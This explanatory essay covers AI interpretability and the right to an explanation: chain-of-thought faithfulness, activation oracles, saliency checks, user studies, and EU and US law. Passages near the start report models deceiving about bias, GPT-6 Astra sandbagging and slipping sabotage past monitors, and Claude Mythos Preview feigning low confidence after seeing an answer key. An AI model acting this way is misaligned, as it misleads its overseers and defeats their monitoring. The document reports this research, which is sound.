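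Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often openly aimed for the good cause in their reasoning, while the Claude models often claimed to ignore the bet. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and repeatedly described it as honest. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude. They mostly saw summaries of Claude's reasoning, but when they checked Opus 4.8's full reasoning, they found that the model almost never acknowledged the influence.

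The giraffe experiment is stronger evidence than most hint tests because it doesn't depend on single runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, so a mismatch in one run may be partly chance. Betley and colleagues compared distributions of answers, and they estimated how much bias went unacknowledged using assumptions that favored each model.

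Some developers rely on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

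OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model that misbehaves less would have less misbehavior to disclose, but that wouldn't explain how it escaped detection when it did misbehave. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It concludes that auditors need techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

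### Explanations that help readers predict a model

All these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked how much readers can learn from an explanation even if it is imperfect. If a model judges that a patient doesn't have heart disease and says that his age was important, a reader should be better at predicting its judgment of a similar but older patient. The researchers measured this as

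gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70 percent of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The models' own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

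In 5 to 15 percent of cases, however, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, that explanation implied it would continue again, but it chose to swerve, which still killed the men.

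The positive result is compatible with Claude's false account of how it adds. An explanation can correctly identify the inputs that matter and still misdescribe the steps between input and output, and knowing which inputs matter is enough for many predictions. The five readers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would benefit equally.

### Putting activations into words

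Researchers can also try to translate a model's activations directly, without relying on what the model writes about itself. The activations do seem to contain something to translate. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes on a model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read all the reasoning.

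A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models, called oracles, to answer many questions about another model's activations. The researchers insert the activations into the oracle's processing as if they were words in its prompt, then ask a question in English, such as whether the other model has a secret goal. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely.

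The best test is to ask an oracle about something researchers planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained new facts or harmful tendencies into models, then gave the oracles activations from text that didn't mention the planted information. The oracles could often recover it, although none had been trained on activations from models altered in this way. They did better than every other method the researchers compared on three of four tasks.

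Without such a test, a fluent description may come from the oracle's general knowledge. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that systems for describing another model's activations could do well on common tests without access to those activations. If a text is about Paris, a language model can infer from the text alone that another model processing it represents France. Researchers therefore need to compare each system with a version that receives the same text but no activations.

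In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model came across the answer key while working on a problem. According to a system that translates activations into text, the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. The model then did so, which fits the translation, but a reader who knew about the answer key could have made up the same story.

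In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model describes a list of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information. But the description may still be false as a human would read it, because the two models learn together and could come to use some words as a code. A researcher can test a particular statement by changing it, rebuilding the activations from the edited description, and putting them back into the original model to see whether its behaviour changes as the new wording implies.

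*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines the two lines of research. Its system turns the activations behind each token of written reasoning into words, using the same kind of averaged slopes as Anthropic's J-lens. A classifier then learns which patterns of change in these words from layer to layer go with unfaithful reasoning. Such a system could show where the reasoning stops matching the computation, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the examples of unfaithful reasoning that the classifier learns from.

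### The illusion of explanatory depth

Even if one of these systems gave users a true explanation, they might not notice how much of it they had failed to understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked 16 graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required them to understand the mechanism. Larger groups of undergraduates showed the same pattern.

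Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities and absent for procedures such as baking biscuits. People know whether they can name a capital, but they easily mistake familiarity with a device, or the ability to see its parts, for knowledge of how it works.

People are prone to this mistake with explanations of neural networks because these explanations describe mechanisms. Someone who reads that a model "estimates the total and works out the last digit separately" may feel that they understand how it adds. To find out how much they understand, they would have to try to explain how the two results combine or predict which sums the model gets wrong. Chatbot users rarely have to do either, so their satisfaction is weak evidence even of their understanding.

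### Maps that hardly depend on the network

An explanation can also satisfy experts for years without describing the network well. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score. Other kinds adjust the calculation to produce a cleaner map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

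Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. The researchers pointed out that these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using any information about the network. People find a map that outlines a bird convincing because they would look at the bird too. The simplest method and Grad-CAM passed the test.

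Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Later researchers argued that some maps fail partly because of the images, since even a good map has little else to highlight when the object is always in the middle on a plain background. Still, asking people which maps they preferred could not have revealed that some maps don't depend on the weights.

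### When a clear model doesn't help people catch its errors

True explanations would still be worth having if they helped people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price.

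People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting the prices it would estimate, but they didn't follow its estimates more closely when those were good. The model priced a few unusual apartments far too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see its weights corrected these errors less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from how odd the apartments were.

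*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied how explanations affect people's reliance on AI advice. Roughly 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the advice and how confident the system was, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had influenced the advice. Advice generally improved people's accuracy. Adding an explanation didn't improve it further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

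An average score can hide this problem. Suppose the system is right 84 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people accept its advice more often:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice when it is right | 90% | 95% |
| Accept the advice when it is wrong | 60% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Share of the system's errors that people catch | 40% | 25% |

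In these invented figures, people become slightly more accurate overall but catch far fewer errors. That might be fine for sorting beer reviews, but it would defeat the purpose of asking a doctor to check a diagnosis, which is to catch errors.

### Experiments with chatbots' explanations

People respond similarly to explanations from language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The sources and contradictions gave people something to check besides how convincing the explanation sounded.

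In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer, for example by adding "I am not sure". People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is one of the clearer cases in which information from inside a model, here a single number for each answer, helped ordinary users.

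A false explanation can be more persuasive than a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 11,780 judgments from 589 people, many about whether news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines more than a bare statement that the headline was true. People found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, but a deceptive explanation can have valid logic and a false premise.

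### Whether anyone has tested mechanistic accounts on users

Researchers therefore need to measure satisfaction, truth and usefulness separately. Participants in Danry and colleagues' study found false explanations persuasive. Claude's false account of how it adds numbers may well satisfy a reader. A model's explanation of itself can help people predict its behavior without describing its internal steps. People who saw the apartment model's weights had a true explanation, but they missed more errors than people who did not see the weights.

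Of these, the apartment experiment comes closest to testing a full mechanistic account. With two features, the weights are the whole mechanism, and anyone can follow it with a calculator. The result is a reason not to assume that a true and complete account will protect users. But the experiment covers only a formula with two inputs and one kind of decision, so it can't show how people would use an account of a large network, which would have to leave almost everything out.

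Most of the other experiments tested highlighted words or explanations that a language model wrote. Researchers who have tested mechanistic research on people have mostly looked at whether people can tell what a single neuron responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly activated a neuron in an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new images would also activate it. People were right 92 percent of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, and 82 percent after seeing artificial images that researchers had generated to activate the neuron as much as possible. Someone guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

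Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar test on nine networks and collected more than 100,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network Cammarata studied. These experiments test truth and understanding together, because people can predict a neuron's response only if the examples are representative and people grasp what the examples have in common. The experiments don't test whether knowing about the neuron helps anyone decide when to rely on the network.

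Anthropic's auditing game tested usefulness, but the participants were research teams looking for a hidden goal, and the teams with access to the weights also had the training data. An experiment on ordinary users could start with how Claude adds numbers. Researchers could give one group the schoolbook account, another the account of the two parallel paths, and a third no explanation, then ask everyone how satisfied they were and which new sums the model would get wrong. They would also need to measure which group caught the most mistakes when relying on the model's answers, since the group that predicted best might not check most carefully.

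## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

Courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation without waiting for such experiments. The most important European ruling so far concerns a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her.

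Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly consented to. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

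Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, and the phone operator had turned CK down. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court had already held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law by neither informing CK properly nor justifying its refusal. The company told her nothing more, and the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it work out exactly what the company had to tell her.

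The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records the minimum that the expert thought CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value she was given for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone in an age band counts alike

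The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company was to add a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone comfortable with mathematics could then have recomputed her score. For a simple scoring formula, the information the expert asked for comes close to a full mechanistic account.

### What the Court of Justice required instead

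The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how "the mechanism involved" functions and of its result. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

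The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court therefore uses "mechanism" in a much coarser sense than interpretability researchers do. A printout of weights would fail its test, and so would most attribution graphs if sent to a customer without further explanation.

Under the judgment, a company should find simple ways to describe its reasons or criteria, but doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It left the decision in CK's case to the court in Vienna.

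A single counterfactual may not be enough. Ruth's bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt of £6,000, but she wouldn't learn that the bank had also used her income and her time in her job. The bank would be safer listing all three factors and saying how changes in each would have affected her score.

Richard de la Tour (2024) was the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which means he gave the judges an independent opinion before they ruled. He thought a company should describe its method, its criteria and the weight of each criterion. It could also choose to disclose the algorithm, as long as it added something the person could understand. He also suggested anonymised examples of similar cases for comparison. The Court followed much of his reasoning but didn't make weights or examples a general requirement.

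Both agreed that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain a decision. This matters more for a neural network than for a formula with a few factors, because a bank can't describe the principles its network actually applied unless it knows them.

### A clear explanation that was false

Dun & Bradstreet had given CK some information, including a score that suggested very good credit. Yet the refusal was based on profiling that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

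Nobody outside the company knows how it reached the second result, but a made-up example can show how such a gap might arise. Suppose an applicant is scored on three factors and needs an overall score of 50. The company tells her that the factors count equally, but the system gives the third 80 percent of the weight and the other two 10 percent each.

| Factor | Her value | Contribution as explained | Contribution in the real system |
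|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 30.0 | 9 |
| Second | 80 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Third | 10 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Total | | 60 | 25 |

The explanation "We gave three factors equal weight" is false, although it is concise, intelligible and easy to remember. An applicant who believed it would badly underestimate how much the third factor mattered.

The Court addressed this with the words "actually applied". If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile that the phone operator used, CK could demand it under her right to see her own data. If the company had calculated two different results, it had to explain how it reached the one used against her. In the terms used for neural networks, the explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible.

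CK could tell something was wrong only because a good score didn't fit with a refusal. If the false explanation had also implied a refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it. Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for people to verify the link between method and result themselves. The Court's ruling requires a true explanation but doesn't include that condition, so people may have to rely on someone else to check it.

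### Checking what the individual can't see

When a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the individual may see. The Court of Justice ruled that Austria couldn't keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The GDPR separately lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work.

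The Vienna court had seen that this arrangement has a drawback, because the person who most wants to check the explanation may not get the details. But many people couldn't use the details anyway, and an authority can run tests that they can't. In the invented example, an official with access to the system could expose the false explanation by raising the third factor by 10 points and seeing whether the total rose by 3.3 or by 8.

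It isn't settled how much a court may demand for this purpose. In a dispute over phone bills, the Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could order a company to produce its "black box data, the source code and the algorithm" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The Court of Justice found a second request, in a case between the same parties, manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

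### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Bulgarian court based its question on the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has two separate rules about understanding high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system, to make it transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. If Ruth's bank bought its network from a software company, Article 13 would require the company to give this information to the bank but not to Ruth.

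Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, including many used for hiring and credit, but excludes those that help run critical infrastructure.

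The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would add little for CK. It matters more when an employee makes the decision with help from an AI system, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are *solely* automated. But a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve whatever the system recommends. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a recent fine, still open to appeal, on a company whose system shut down people's accounts on an online platform, and says a nominal review is unlikely to be enough.

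Neither article requires an account of a network's internal steps. A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling Ruth that a loan officer relied mainly on the network's score, and that the score was low mainly because of her debt and short time in the job. These statements would have to be true, but the bank could make them without describing any of the network's units.

### What the 2026 postponement changed

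The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. For systems on the Annex III list, it postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027. Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers of these systems don't yet have to comply with it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the high-risk duties.

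The amendment doesn't change the starting date of Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 and therefore postponed.

This could mean that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 would be in force but apply to nothing. Alternatively, a high-risk system "listed in Annex III" could mean any system on the existing list, in which case Article 86 would already apply. The first reading seems more natural because the list gets its legal effect from Article 6, but the amendment doesn't address the question and a court may have to answer it.

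Another amended rule could delay the right further. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed chapter takes effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If this limit covers Article 86, a bank that keeps an old network unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under that article. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. None of this affects the GDPR, so someone in CK's position can rely on the 2025 judgment now.

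### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

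The explanations can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against them. If Ruth's bank were American, it could write "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment", both from the government's sample form. She would learn what to work on, but not that paying off £6,000 would have been enough. She would learn more if the bank followed the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data.

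Under American law, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it would seem strange. In the commentary's example, a lender who scores the age of an applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what this has to do with repaying a loan.

Lenders may choose their own method of identifying the principal reasons. The commentary mentions one method, finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified. This works well for a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. It works less well for Ruth's bank, because the unit h₂ combines debt with time in the job. Her penalty comes from having both a large debt and a new job, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Two honest lenders with identical networks could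 therefore list her reasons in different orders.

### Laws for the developers of frontier models

CK and Ruth each had one decision to dispute. Laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are mostly meant to prevent large-scale harm, and their requirements are different.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents.

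Both laws require evidence that someone has looked for dangers and done something about them, but neither requires a developer to explain how its model produces its outputs. A proponent of the fifth view would recommend roughly the same evidence. A developer could include findings about a model's internals in its risk assessment or rely entirely on tests. As with credit notices, the law limits what a developer can claim. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

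The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can come closer to asking for a mechanism. According to the text of the 2026 amendment on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and can appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers apply to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The AI Office can fine companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

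The amendment doesn't define "explanations" or limit the AI Office to questions a layperson could follow, so an official could ask which circuit makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. But nobody has a full mechanistic account of a large language model, so for now the AI Office will probably learn more from access to the system, which lets its experts run their own tests.

### Evidence for someone who vouches for the short version

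None of these rules entitles an individual to a full mechanistic account, but such an account could still help whoever checks the explanation the individual receives.

Suppose an auditor has to check the bank's statement that each additional £1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by one point. The auditor tests it on 500 people who have been in their jobs for at least ten years and owe less than £30,000, and it is correct every time. But each additional £1,000 lowers Ruth's score by three points, because her debt, unlike that of anyone in the sample, is over the limit at which the penalty in h₂ begins. An auditor who understood h₂ would know to test people on both sides of the limit, and could then tell the bank to correct its statement. Ruth would receive one accurate sentence and wouldn't need to know that h₂ exists.

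A large network has far more places where its behaviour could change than a small one, and even a partial account of the mechanism could help an auditor decide where to look.

An auditor may not have to identify the network's true mechanism. If two incompatible accounts of the bank's network fit all the evidence, but both imply that Ruth would have got the loan with a debt of £6,000, the auditor can vouch for that statement. But the auditor should refuse to confirm any claim by the bank on which the accounts differ, such as that the network treats a change of job as a sign of unreliability.

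Courts may soon have to decide how much an expert needs to understand before vouching for an AI system's result. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers in which an expert prepared a report with software that may use AI and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice whether that check satisfies Article 86 or the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm".

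According to EU Law Radar, requiring a full account would make commercial software almost unusable in court, because no seller would disclose that much. Accepting the expert's judgment alone is also risky, because a result can look right to an experienced person and still be wrong. CK's case suggests a compromise in which the seller shows the details to the court in confidence and the parties receive a shorter explanation that the court has checked. An expert could check a formula like the one behind CK's score today, but would have to rely mostly on tests to check a large neural network, even if the seller handed over every weight.
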